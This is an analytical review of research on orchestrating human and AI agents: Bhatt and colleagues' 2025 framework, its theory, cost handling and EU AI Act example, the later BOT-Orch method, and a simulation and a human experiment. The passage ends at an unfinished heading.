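# When to orchestrate multiple AI agents: the framework of Umang Bhatt and colleagues

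## The question and the rule for choosing an agent

Anyone with access to several AI models, or to a model and a knowledgeable colleague, has to decide who gets each piece of work. Orchestration is a common name for making that decision by rule, but researchers also use the word for other things. In Sakana AI's *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, a trained model orchestrates by directing a pool of other models and, for hard coding problems, setting up a pipeline of planners, coders and verifiers.

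In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) use "orchestrate" more narrowly, to mean choosing among several agents for each task. They ask when making that choice is worthwhile. An agent is anything that takes a task and returns an answer, so the candidates can include a person, an AI model, and a person working with a model's help. Tasks arrive one after another, and each goes to exactly one agent. Despite the abstract's phrase "orchestrating the interactions between multiple agents", the agents don't split tasks, check each other's answers or exchange messages.

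Bhatt and eight colleagues posted the paper to arXiv on 17 March 2025. It seems to have remained a preprint, since co-author Ilia Sucholutsky's publication page lists no journal or conference for it.

Bhatt and colleagues argue that earlier work overestimates how well a group of agents will perform and underestimates what the group will cost. A strong model costs more per question than a weak one, and a human expert may be unavailable. A rule that ignores both facts will keep recommending agents the user cannot afford or cannot reach. Their framework accounts for cost and availability, but they still conclude cautiously that "it is not clear if orchestration is helpful outright".

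Whether orchestration helps depends a good deal on the baseline. Bhatt and colleagues compare it with a random orchestrator, which picks an agent uniformly at random for every task. They define "appropriateness" as the best correctness that choosing can achieve, divided by the random orchestrator's correctness. The other baseline uses the single agent with the highest average correctness for every task. This baseline is harder to beat, and it is the one that matters to a user who already has a good model and wonders whether to use others as well.

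### Regions, estimates and the score

The framework sorts tasks into regions, which are categories such as school subjects. Within a region, each agent has a fixed chance of answering correctly, called its correctness. If a model is right on 90% of algebra questions and 60% of geometry questions, the framework treats it as having a 90% chance on every algebra question.

Averaging over the regions gives an agent's long-run correctness:

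long-run correctness = sum over all regions of P(region) × P(agent correct in that region)

P(region) is the share of tasks that come from the region. If three quarters of the questions are algebra and the rest are geometry, the model above has a long-run correctness of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.825.

When a task arrives, the orchestrator notes its region and computes a score for every agent:

score = correctness in the current region × long-run correctness

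The agent with the highest score gets the task. The first factor concerns the current task, and the second takes future tasks into account.

Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so the orchestrator has to estimate them as it goes. Bhatt and colleagues use two standard Bayesian tools, a Dirichlet model for how often each region comes up and a Beta-Binomial model for how often each agent is right. Both start with a guess and update it by counting. For example, the estimate of an agent's accuracy in algebra might start at 1/2, as if the agent had already answered one question correctly and one incorrectly. If it then gets seven of ten real questions right, the estimate becomes 8/12, or about 0.67. After a thousand real questions, the two imaginary ones barely affect the estimate.

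The Dirichlet model does the same for regions. If the orchestrator starts with one imaginary task in each of two regions and then observes eight real tasks, six of them algebra, it estimates the share of algebra as 7/10. The starting guesses keep the orchestrator from writing off an agent after a single wrong answer. A position paper for a 2026 machine learning conference, listed among the publications of MCML, a Munich research centre, defends the general approach. It argues that the layer that orchestrates the agents should follow Bayesian principles, but the language models themselves need not.

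The orchestrator accounts for cost and availability last. It divides each score by the agent's cost, so an agent that costs half as much needs only half the score to tie. It then applies a mask, a list with a one or a zero for each agent, and a zero removes the agent from consideration however good its record is. Each zero comes from a constraint, a yes-or-no rule about whether an agent may take a given task. An expert who has gone home for the day gets a zero, and so does a model that company policy bars from medical questions. The orchestrator then picks the remaining agent with the highest ratio of score to cost.

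### Why the score can choose badly

Leave cost and constraints aside, and suppose there are two equally common regions and two agents whose correctness the user knows exactly.

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of agent A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Correctness of agent B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Score of agent A | 0.30 | 0.20 | |
| Score of agent B | 0.35 | 0.63 | |

B has the higher score in both regions, so B gets every task and overall correctness is 0.70. But A is the better agent in region 1. Sending region 1 to A and region 2 to B would give (0.6 + 0.9) / 2, or 0.75. Choosing by score still beats the random orchestrator, which reaches 0.60, but only because it sends every task to the best single agent.

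The problem follows from Bhatt and colleagues' own assumption that "the future is independent of the current time-step". Giving a region 1 task to A today does not change which tasks arrive tomorrow, and the orchestrator can still give those tasks to B. So today's choice affects only the chance that today's answer is right, and the user does best by maximising that chance alone. Weighting that chance by long-run correctness sometimes leaves the ranking of agents unchanged and sometimes makes it worse, but never improves it.

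With the other figures unchanged, A would have to be right about 66% of the time in region 1, where B is right 50% of the time, to score higher than B there. This distortion puts specialists at a disadvantage, since they are good in one region and mediocre elsewhere, even though they are the reason to orchestrate.

No other purpose seems to fully justify the second factor. If the user had to commit to one agent for all remaining tasks, long-run correctness would matter a great deal, but the region of the first task would hardly matter. If B could take only a limited number of tasks, the current choice would affect later ones, but the user ought to save B for region 2, and the score favours the opposite choice. The best defence is probably statistical. When an agent has answered only two algebra questions, its record in other subjects is useful evidence about its algebra. However, a sensible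 estimate would give that evidence less weight as the algebra record grew, and the score does not.

### The constraint from the EU AI Act

Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the mask with the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI systems. Their constraint allows only humans to handle high-risk tasks, so every AI model gets a zero for those tasks. They cite the amendments that the European Parliament proposed in June 2023, before the Union settled the final text.

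Human oversight means something different in the final text. The wording as of July 2026, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, presupposes that an AI system does the work. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article goes further only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

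So the paper's constraint is much stricter than the law. The two also cover different things, since a mask determines who receives a task and Article 14 governs how a provider builds a system and how people supervise it. The closest mask to Article 14 would probably allow high-risk tasks to go to a person helped by a model, a pairing already among the paper's agents. Even that would only approximate the article, which does not require a person to take part in every answer.

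These duties do not apply yet either. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026 whose text is on EUR-Lex, they begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. A system already on the market by then falls under them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards, only one of which had appeared by that month. As of December 2026, Article 14 does not bind anyone who builds a high-risk system, so a user who copied the paper's mask would bar AI from work that the Act allows it to do. The framework does not depend on this example, because the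 user can put any rule in the mask.

### Other limits

The orchestrator needs a task's region before it can choose an agent. School questions come with a subject label, but most requests to a chatbot do not, so someone would have to draw up categories and sort each request into one. The categories also have to separate tasks that different agents do better. If A is better at easy geometry and B at hard geometry, a single region for geometry hides the difference, however many results are counted.

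The framework also assumes that agents stay the same. Its counts weight a right answer from last year as much as one from yesterday. But companies update their models, and people learn or get tired. Suppose an agent has answered 1,000 questions, 90% of them correctly, and an update then cuts its correctness to 50%. After another 100 questions, the estimate of its correctness would still be 86%.

Bhatt and colleagues specify no step for exploration, the practice of trying an agent in order to learn about it. This does no harm if the user can mark every agent's answer to every question, but normally the user sees only the answer of the agent that got the task. Early bad luck can then have a lasting effect. Suppose agents A and B both start with an estimate of 1/2, and the first task happens to go to B, which gets it wrong. B's estimate drops to 1/3, so the next task goes to A, and B gets no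 more tasks as long as A's estimate stays above 1/3. Even if B is right 90% of the time and A only half the time, the user might never learn this from the counts.

### BOT-Orch, a later method

Two of the nine authors, Francesco Quinzan and Umang Bhatt, returned to the problem in May 2026 with new collaborators. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (Oliver, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does not cite the earlier paper, but its method, BOT-Orch, addresses each of these limits in some way. The May version uses only one agent per task. *Learning to Orchestrate Heterogeneous Agents under Uncertainty*, a version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also considers when to combine several agents' outputs.

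BOT-Orch treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler in front of several slot machines, who learns only about the machine he plays and has to split his coins between the one that looks best and the ones he knows little about. For each agent the method keeps a running average of past rewards in which old results fade. From that average it subtracts a penalty, and it turns the results into probabilities:

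P(choosing an agent) is proportional to exp(η × (average reward − λ × mismatch))

It then draws an agent at random with those probabilities. η sets how strongly the draw favours the leading agent, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The random draw allows exploration because an agent that has fallen behind still gets an occasional task.

The mismatch is the distance between the probability distribution of the agent's outputs and the reference distribution, which describes the outputs that the task calls for. Oliver and colleagues measure this distance by optimal transport, the least total effort needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability. For a yes-or-no diagnosis with a known right answer, the mismatch is the probability that the agent assigns to the wrong answer.

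This penalty serves the same purpose as regions in the earlier framework. Each agent has one average reward across all tasks, and only the mismatch depends on the particular task. Without the penalty, BOT-Orch can do little more than search for the best single agent.

Oliver and colleagues also state a theorem about regret, the total shortfall against an ideal orchestrator that knows every agent's true reward and mismatch, but their proof supports a weaker result. According to the theorem, regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of tasks, so the average shortfall per task would shrink towards zero. However, the proof compares BOT-Orch with one fixed agent, whereas the ideal orchestrator may switch agents from task to task. The updates in the proof also use every agent's reward at every step, although the experiments reveal only the chosen agent's. The proof therefore supports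 only the claim that a user who sees every agent's results will do about as well in the long run as the best single agent, with penalties included.

Oliver and colleagues also tested an AI agent alongside a simulated human expert, using a public dataset of 569 breast cancer cases, each benign or malignant. The AI agent was a simple statistical classifier, and the simulated expert had a preset accuracy. Each run had 114 patients, and the experimenters distorted the measurements of some of them to imitate a change in the patient population. The classifier was right on 98.2% of ordinary patients and 80.7% of those with distorted measurements. The simulated expert was right on 88.0% and 94.7%, oddly doing better on the distorted cases.

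When ordinary and distorted patients were mixed together, BOT-Orch diagnosed 98.0% correctly, compared with 90.7% for the same method without the penalty. (A second table gives 98.8% for what appears to be the same setting.) When 57 ordinary patients came first and 57 distorted ones followed, BOT-Orch diagnosed 99.3% correctly, compared with 90.5% without the penalty.

These results are much weaker evidence than they look, because the reference distribution in this test is the patient's true diagnosis. The classifier's mismatch is 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, and this number goes into the formula before the orchestrator chooses. With the settings of the experiment (η = 5, λ = 3) and equal average rewards, a mistake by the classifier shifts the odds to more than 500,000 to one in favour of the human. In effect, the orchestrator has advance information about when the AI will err,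 which a clinic would have only if it already had the diagnosis.

The accuracy figures support the same conclusion. An orchestrator that knew only which patients were distorted would send those patients to the human and the ordinary ones to the classifier. Its accuracy in the second condition would be about 0.96, well below BOT-Orch's 0.993. Oliver and colleagues list the need for suitable reference distributions as a limitation, and say these may be hard to obtain in open-ended settings. The triage test does not show how BOT-Orch would perform with a reference that someone could obtain in practice.

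Without the penalty this leak does not occur, but orchestration also brings little benefit. In the second condition, the plain bandit scored 0.905, the same as choosing at random. The simulated expert would have reached about 0.91 by taking every patient, though the results don't include this comparison. Oliver and colleagues report that some runs of the plain bandit ended up sending everyone to the AI and others sent everyone to the human. A small penalty did not fix this kind of problem. With λ at 1, the total of correct diagnoses minus penalties fell to 98.0, from 103.2 with no penalty. They attribute the drop to the penalty keeping work away from the human during the first 57 patients, which lowered the human's average reward through disuse before the distorted cases arrived.

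## When choosing between agents beats using one: the theory

The theory of Bhatt and colleagues rests on appropriateness, their comparison with the random orchestrator. In symbols:

appropriateness = C_max / C_rand

C_max is the correctness of an ideal orchestrator, which always picks the best agent for the region, and C_rand is that of the random one:

C_max = sum over all regions of P(region) × highest correctness of any agent there

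C_rand = sum over all regions of P(region) × average correctness of the agents there

An appropriateness of 2 means that ideal choices would produce twice as many right answers as random ones.

By definition, appropriateness is exactly 1 if the agents are equally good within every region, because the highest correctness then equals the average everywhere. If they differ in even one region that comes up, appropriateness is above 1 and a gain over the random orchestrator is possible, so the requirement for a possible gain is very weak.

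### Theorem 3.1

The theorem relates appropriateness to the dissimilarity between agents. Its proof needs only one region, where the dissimilarity of two agents is the higher correctness divided by the lower. For example, an agent that is always right and one that is right half the time have a dissimilarity of 2.

In words, the theorem is that dissimilar agents can make orchestration worthwhile. Bhatt and colleagues prove it by constructing an example. There are K agents and a single region. One agent is always right, and each of the others is right with probability 1 − ε, where ε is some number between 0 and 1. The ideal orchestrator always uses the perfect agent, so C_max = 1. The random orchestrator picks the perfect agent one time in K and one of the others the rest of the time, so

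C_rand = (1/K) × 1 + ((K − 1)/K) × (1 − ε) = 1 − ε(K − 1)/K

Appropriateness is 1 divided by this number. As K grows, the random orchestrator almost never picks the perfect agent, and appropriateness approaches 1/(1 − ε), the dissimilarity between the perfect agent and any other.

For example, with ten agents and ε = 0.2, the random orchestrator is right 82% of the time, so appropriateness is 1/0.82, or about 1.22. Adding more of the weaker agents moves it towards 1.25.

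This shows only that a case with a gain exists. Appropriateness can be lower than the agents' dissimilarity. For example, if the pool consists only of the two agents with a dissimilarity of 2, the random orchestrator is right 75% of the time and appropriateness is 1.33. In a single region, appropriateness cannot exceed dissimilarity, because a random choice is on average at least as good as always using the worst agent.

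Bhatt and colleagues also write that redundant agents lower appropriateness in this example, but in the proof, adding agents identical to the weaker ones raises it from 1.11 with two agents to 1.22 with ten. Only copies of the perfect agent would lower it.

The theorem also doesn't cover everything that the abstract attributes to the theory. According to the abstract, orchestration depends on "performance or cost differentials between agents", but neither the theorem nor its proof includes a cost.

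A bigger problem for a user deciding whether to orchestrate is that the best policy in the example gives every task to one agent, the perfect one. The gain over the best single agent is therefore exactly 1, meaning no gain. The proof shows the value of knowing which agent is best, but not any value in switching between agents.

### Three expertise profiles

Whether switching between agents helps depends on how their strengths differ across regions. Bhatt and colleagues distinguish three expertise profiles. In an invariant profile, all agents are about equally good in each region. In a dominant profile, one agent is best in every region. In a varying profile, different agents are best in different regions.

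The profiles come from *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which studied what kind of help to give a person who always makes the final decision. The options included no help, a model's prediction and the consensus of other people. Each profile in that paper described one person under different forms of support, whereas a profile in the 2025 paper describes a group of agents. The idea carries over fairly naturally because a person helped by a model counts as a separate agent.

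They drew the profiles from a pilot with 20 people, half of whom classified images of animals while the other half answered exam questions in four subjects. Almost all the profiles in the image group were varying, because the experimenters had corrupted the pictures so that each form of support failed on different animals. The exam group showed all three profiles.

Bhatt, Chen and colleagues then simulated people with these profiles and tested Modiste, their tool for learning which support to show. It beat the fixed policies by a statistically significant margin only for people with varying profiles. For these people, always showing the language model's answer on the exam questions led to an error rate 12 percentage points above the ideal, and the better version of Modiste cut the gap to 5 points.

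A further experiment with 80 people had similar results. On the corrupted images, Modiste beat every fixed policy. On the exam questions, most participants did better with the language model (an early GPT-3.5 model) in every subject, and Modiste did no better on average than always showing them the model's answers. So the varying profile was common on the images, where the experimenters had built it in, but much rarer on the exam questions, even though they had chosen the four subjects to bring out differences between people and the model.

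### Two cases with the same appropriateness

The 2025 paper's appendix lists example matrices for four agents and three regions. In each region, the dominant matrix and the varying matrix contain the same four correctness values but assign them to different agents. The figures below are calculated from those matrices, with all regions equally common.

| | Dominant | Varying |
|---|---|---|
| C_max | 0.793 | 0.793 |
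| C_rand | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Appropriateness | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| Correctness of the best single agent | 0.793 | 0.333 |
| Gain over the best single agent | 1.00 | 2.38 |

Appropriateness is the same in both cases because it depends only on the highest and average values in each region, not on which agents they belong to. Yet in the dominant case, the user should find the best agent and stop orchestrating. Orchestration is useful in the varying case, where every agent is right about a third of the time overall and choosing by region more than doubles that.

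It helps to split appropriateness into two factors, with C_best for the correctness of the best single agent:

appropriateness = (C_best / C_rand) × (C_max / C_best)

The first factor is the gain from finding the best agent, and the second is the gain from switching between agents. The 2.38 comes entirely from the first factor in the dominant case and entirely from the second in the varying case.

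The first factor has some value, because someone who knows nothing about the available agents may well choose almost at random, and an orchestrator that learns from results would then help. But this benefit ends once the user knows which agent is best, and a one-off test of all the agents would provide the same benefit. The first factor is also easy to inflate. Adding four agents that are always wrong to either group would halve C_rand and raise appropriateness to 4.76 without giving anyone more right answers.

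### The condition for beating the best single agent

Let the best single agent handle everything, and then ask what switching could add. In each region the most that it can add is the lead of that region's best agent over the best single agent:

C_max − C_best = sum over all regions of P(region) × (highest correctness there − correctness of the best single agent there)

No term in this sum can be negative, and all of them are zero if the best single agent is best or tied for best in every region. So choosing beats every single agent only if no agent is best or tied for best in all regions. The gain depends on how often other agents outperform the best single agent and by how much. It is also limited by how good the best single agent is. If that agent is right 90% of the time, perfect choices can improve on it by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

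Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, had already proved this impossibility for one human and one algorithm. If either is at least as good as the other on every type of case, no combination can beat both. Their proof covers blending the two answers as well as choosing between them, as long as the combined error on each type of case lies between the two individual errors. They also show that a combination can beat both even when the human and the algorithm do badly on the same types of case, provided that one does much worse on them than the other.

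Research on choosing algorithms usually uses the best single agent as the baseline. In *Automated Algorithm Selection*, Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018) call it the single best solver and measure a selector by how much of the gap between it and an ideal selector is closed. They report that good selectors have closed between 25% and 96% of that gap on hard combinatorial problems. *FRAME* (2026), which selects among methods for detecting manipulated images, has separate theorems for beating an equal blend of all the methods and for beating the best one. The second theorem also assumes that the best method is suboptimal on a non-negligible share of images. Work on language models sometimes still uses a baseline that is easier to beat than the best single agent. *SCX Router* (2026), for example, states explicitly that it measures "improvement over a uniformly sampled candidate, not over a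 strong fixed policy".

Language models often meet the condition. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) found no model that led in every domain. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) found that using one fixed model for each type of task captured most of the possible gain, measured on the same questions used to choose the models.

But C_max assumes that the orchestrator never errs, so meeting the condition does not guarantee a gain in practice. In the earlier example, agent A is right 60% of the time in region 1 and 40% in region 2, while agent B is right 50% and 90% of the time. Perfect choices give an overall correctness of 0.75, against 0.70 for B alone. If the orchestrator puts a fraction e of tasks in the wrong region, each mistake lowers the chance of a correct answer by 0.1 in region 1 and by 0.5 in region 2. Overall correctness becomes 0.75 − 0.3e, so the gain disappears once the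 orchestrator missorts one task in six.

Donahue and colleagues give a more drastic example, in which a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. Relying on whichever is more accurate on each type of case would reduce the error to 0.425. But the doctor mostly trusts the less accurate one on each type, and the combined error is 0.79, worse than either alone.

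Defining regions, grading answers and sorting tasks also cost something, and the gain has to cover that:

value of a right answer × (C_orch − C_best) > extra cost per task

C_orch is the correctness the orchestrator achieves, mistakes included. The extra cost includes any difference in what the agents charge. In the example with A and B, if both charge the same and a right answer is worth one dollar more than a wrong one, even a perfect orchestrator must cost less than five cents per task to be worth using.

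### What cost changes

Price differences can justify switching between agents even when one agent is the most accurate on every task, because a cheaper agent may still be the better buy for easy tasks. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) compared models available by early 2025 on the expected cost of getting one correct solution, with a human expert as the fallback. For two-digit addition, the small model Llama-3.1-8B was cheapest, at about $0.00005 per correct solution, compared with $0.019 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. For problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, o1 was cheaper, at $2.85 compared with $15.33 for Llama-3.1-8B. The abstract's claim about cost differentials is therefore reasonable, even though the theorem doesn't support it. Cost differences alone are not sufficient, however, because if two agents are equally accurate and one is cheaper for every task,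 the user should always use the cheaper one.

The framework's handling of cost is more doubtful. Its rule divides an agent's score by the agent's cost, and the appendix includes a "misaligned" cost matrix for testing this. The figures here are calculated from that matrix and the dominant matrix, and are not the paper's own. When the rule ignores cost, the dominant agent gets every task, is right 79.3% of the time and costs an average of 94 units per task. Dividing by cost leaves it the first two regions but gives the third to another agent, which is right only 30.3% of the time there, compared with 87.7% for the dominant agent. Overall accuracy falls to 60.2% and the average cost to 58 units.

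Over 300 tasks, the user saves about 10,800 units but loses about 57 right answers, a saving of roughly 190 units for each right answer lost. This is worthwhile if getting a task right rather than wrong is worth less than 190 units to the user, as it might be when sorting a large pile of old documents, but not if errors do serious harm, as in medicine. The rule doesn't take this value into account, so it makes the same choice whether a right answer is worth 10 units or 10,000.

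The ratio makes sense if the user can keep trying and each attempt is independent. Cost divided by the probability of success is then the expected cost of one correct answer, as Erol and colleagues point out. An agent that succeeds 30.3% of the time needs 3.3 attempts on average, which may still be cheaper than one attempt by an expensive agent. But retrying requires someone to recognise wrong answers, and in Bhatt and colleagues' framework each task gets one attempt by one agent.

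Assuming that repeated attempts are independent is also a problem. Erol and colleagues define the probability of success for a particular problem, while the framework averages correctness over a region. An agent that is right on 30% of a region's questions might get the same 30% right every time and never solve the rest, so the expected cost of a correct answer to those remaining questions would be infinite, even if each attempt were cheap.

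Without retries, the ratio of accuracy to cost can favour very poor agents. An agent that is right 10% of the time at a cost of 1 scores higher than one that is right 95% of the time at a cost of 10. *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning* (2026) reports accuracy per unit of cost, but cautions that when cost is measured in API prices, the figure may be meaningful only for comparing methods of similar accuracy.

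Subtracting cost avoids this problem:

net score = correctness − λ × cost

λ is the value the user places on one unit of cost, measured in right answers. In the appendix example, the expensive agent keeps the third region as long as λ is below about 1/190. A user who has a budget instead of a price can use the same rule. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) proves that, if the budget is too small for the most accurate strategy, some λ yields a strategy that spends exactly the budget and is the best available at that cost. The rule can also recommend giving up, which a ratio cannot do. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) uses it in this way, to stop work on a proof when the chance that another attempt succeeds no longer justifies its cost.

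Bhatt and colleagues describe the effect of misaligned costs on appropriateness one way in their main text and another way in the caption of the accompanying figure. In the appendix example, appropriateness falls from 2.38 to 1.81 if it is still defined in terms of correctness and the cost-based choices replace the ideal ones. Also dividing by cost could give a different result, but the measure would no longer be how many more right answers the user gets.

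## Two tests: a simulated population and people solving mathematics problems

Bhatt and colleagues tested their framework on a simulated population that has to adapt to a changing world, and on people answering mathematics questions. They report a very large gain in the simulation and a modest one in the experiment.

### Rogers' Paradox

People work some things out for themselves and copy others. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers published simulations in which a population that could copy did no better than one that couldn't. Researchers call this result Rogers' Paradox. It is surprising because working things out takes effort and often fails, while copying takes little effort.

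The paradox arises because the value of copying depends on how many others copy. Wu, Dale and Hawkins (2024) explain in *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* that copying works well when few people do it and fails badly when everyone copies other copiers. When copiers are rare, most of the people they copy have learned about the world for themselves. As copying spreads, more of what people copy is out of date. Copying stops spreading once copiers do no better than lone learners, and by then the population as a whole does no better than lone learners either.

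Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added an AI system to this model. A simulated person is "adapted" if their behaviour suits the current state of the world. People who learn alone succeed 66% of the time, which a 5% penalty reduces to 62.7%. Adapted people survive each step with probability 0.93 and others with probability 0.85, and newcomers replace the dead. The paper measures adaptation after this turnover, so a population of lone learners scores 0.627 × 0.93, or about 0.58. The AI's knowledge is the average of what the population knows, and people can learn from it without a penalty. Adding the AI left the score at 0.58.

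### The simulation with orchestration

Bhatt and colleagues extended this model to three AI systems. One reflects the people who learned alone in the previous step, another reflects those who copied, and the third reflects everyone. At each step, the orchestrator decides whether each of 1,000 simulated people learns alone or from someone else, and from whom. Anyone who learns from someone else must learn from an AI or one of their ten nearest neighbours. One of the three AIs is always unavailable, and which one is redrawn whenever the world changes.

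Adaptation settled at 0.926 with orchestration and 0.578 without it. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that orchestration resolves Rogers' Paradox.

However, the simulated world hardly ever changes. The probability of a change is 0.0001 per step and a run lasts 4,000 steps, so the expected number of changes is 0.4, and about two thirds of runs would have none. Collins and colleagues used a probability of 0.01 over 200,000 steps, or about 2,000 changes. Copying is risky mainly because information goes out of date, which rarely happens in this simulation.

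The orchestrator's task is easy in such a world, because if 58% of people are adapted, the chance that at least one of ten neighbours is adapted is above 99.9%. An orchestrator that could tell which neighbours were adapted would soon have almost everyone adapted. If Bhatt and colleagues measure adaptation as the earlier paper does, the highest possible score is about 0.93, because some adapted people die at every step. A score of 0.926 would then mean that nearly everyone was adapted nearly all the time.

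Because of the lack of change, the simulation is also a weak test of switching between agents. The orchestrator treats each state of the world as a region, so a run without changes has only one region, and the same AI is unavailable throughout. The gain comes from finding a good teacher, and the simulation hardly tests whether the best teacher varies by region.

The baseline is also unclear. In the main text, people without orchestration learn alone, from a random AI or from a random person, but in the appendix they can only learn alone. This discrepancy probably has little effect on the figure of 0.578, since the paradox is that both populations end up at about the same level. But neither version includes a fixed rule, such as always learning from the same AI, which would be the closest equivalent here to the best single agent.

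Earlier work by Collins and colleagues gives another reason for caution. They made the AI unavailable whenever learning from it was less likely to succeed than learning alone. People used the AI much less, but the population was no better adapted. Adaptation did improve when people could look at the AI's answer first and learn alone if it was wrong. For example, if the AI is right 58% of the time and learning alone works 62.7% of the time, trying the AI first and then learning alone if needed succeeds 84% of the time. This assumes that people can recognise a wrong answer.

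Orchestration resembles the policy that failed, because the orchestrator also chooses before anyone sees an answer. Orchestration's success may come from having more teachers to choose from, from the nearly static world, or from both. Running the simulation again with a change probability of 0.01 would help separate these explanations. Bhatt and colleagues call their simulations coarse and say the simulations are meant to offer general insights.

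### The experiment

Bhatt and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Each person answered 60 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test for language models. Twenty questions came from elementary mathematics, 20 from high school and 20 from college, and each level counts as a region.

There were four groups of 20. The first, an earlier pilot, worked unaided. The other three could hand any question to an AI agent or a human agent. The AI agent was the language model Llama 3.3 70B, which was right on 62% of elementary, 44% of high school and 51% of college questions. The human agent had the average accuracy of the pilot group. The three groups differed in how much guidance they received:

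- The free-choice group decided for themselves when to hand over a question.
- The suggestion group also saw advice from the orchestrator, which they could ignore.
- The forced-handover group saw the same advice, but after a wrong answer of their own they had to hand over their next question at that level.

All three groups worked under lock-in, which meant that anyone who handed over a question had to accept the agent's answer. Bhatt and colleagues also ran the three conditions without lock-in, letting people override the agent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with standard errors for the overall figures. The figures for each level come from the lock-in version.

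| | Elementary | High school | College | Overall, lock-in | Overall, no lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 79.75 | 54.50 | 43.50 | 59.25 ± 4.39 | – |
| Free choice | 75.25 | 51.00 | 48.00 | 58.08 ± 3.14 | 61.58 ± 3.83 |
| Suggestions | 81.00 | 55.50 | 47.75 | 61.42 ± 3.38 | 61.50 ± 3.81 |
| Forced handover | 82.50 | 60.25 | 52.75 | 65.17 ± 2.90 | 66.33 ± 2.86 |

Bhatt and colleagues conclude that access to agents without guidance can harm performance, that suggestions undo this harm, and that forced handover improves performance further.

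### How strong the results are

The evidence for the first two conclusions is very weak. The free-choice group scored 1.2 points below the unaided group, with a standard error of about 5.4 points. The suggestion group scored 3.3 points above the free-choice group, with a standard error of about 4.6. Without lock-in, suggestions made no difference. Bhatt and colleagues also don't say whether they assigned people to groups at random, and the unaided group took part earlier than the rest.

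The evidence for forced handover is stronger. Under lock-in, it beat free choice by 7.1 points, with a standard error of about 4.3. The difference is 1.7 standard errors, short of the two or so that researchers usually require for statistical significance.

The reported errors are probably too large, though. Each overall error equals the root mean square of the errors for the three levels, which is about right only if participants' scores at the three levels are perfectly correlated. If the scores were uncorrelated, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5, and the result would be clearly significant. The actual correlation is probably somewhere in between, so forced handover may well have raised accuracy, but a larger study would have to confirm it.

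### Why forced handover might help

The average participant had little to gain from delegation. The AI was right only 52% of the time overall, and it beat the average person only on college questions. Using the more accurate of the two at each level would give (79.75 + 54.5 + 51) / 3, or 61.75%. That is only 1.04 times the 59.25% scored by the better single agent, the average person working alone. Yet the forced-handover group scored 65.17%.

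One possible reason is that participants differed widely. Someone who gets half the elementary questions right would gain about 30 points at that level by handing them all to the human agent. The standard errors in the pilot imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of 17 to 21 points at each level, partly from luck. A rough calculation from these figures gives an overall accuracy of about 67% if every participant handed over exactly the levels at which an agent was better than they were.

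But the actual rule was much cruder, because one wrong answer forced one handover. If participants otherwise answered alone, as accurately as the pilot group, the same kind of calculation gives only about 62%. The remaining three points could come from chance, from extra handovers that participants chose to make, or from people answering more carefully.

Bhatt and colleagues favour the last explanation, suggesting that the rule made participants more alert. This is plausible, since they lost control of a later question if they made a mistake. Completion times are inconclusive, because the forced-handover group was faster than the free-choice group under lock-in (35 minutes on average against 50) but slower without it (63 against 44). A better test would compare accuracy on the questions people answered themselves, but the paper's accuracy figures cover all questions together.

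The results also depend on the AI agent being weak. A leading model of late 2026 would get almost all of these questions right, so the most accurate policy would be to give it every question.

### Accuracy and points

Participants earned 10 points for each correct answer. Handing a question to the AI cost 3 points and handing it to the human agent cost 7, whether or not the answer was right. The expected points per question for an average participant follow from the accuracy figures:

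| | Elementary | High school | College |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering alone | 7.98 | 5.45 | 4.35 |
| Handing over to the AI | 3.20 | 1.40 | 2.10 |
| Handing over to the human agent | 0.98 | −1.55 | −2.65 |

So an average participant earned more by answering alone at every level. On high school and college questions, even a random guess among the four options earned more on average (2.5 points) than the AI's answer. Participants who wanted points had almost no reason to delegate, and those who ignored the agents may have understood the scoring perfectly. This makes the experiment a poor test of whether people delegate well.

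The orchestrator's advice seems to have ignored these costs. On one of the paper's example screens, the orchestrator advises a participant to give an elementary question to the human agent, but dividing the scores by costs of 7 and 3, as the framework prescribes, would favour the AI. Bhatt and colleagues also give no cost for answering alone, and if it is zero, the division is impossible.

Bhatt and colleagues report accuracy but not points, and forced handover would probably do worse if scored in points. The forced-handover group's extra correct answers, compared with the unaided group, were worth about 36 points per person over the 60 questions. Twelve handovers to the AI, or about five to the human agent, would cancel that gain, and the rule probably forced more than twelve in all.

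Some participants disliked being forced, and one complained of having to hand over questions they knew the answer to. The complaint is reasonable, because after one mistake in elementary mathematics, an average participant still has about an 80% chance of getting the next question right, the same as the human agent, and handing it over loses them 7 points. Other participants said they handed over obscure topics without trying them, or used the agents to save time.

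### How well people delegate in other experiments

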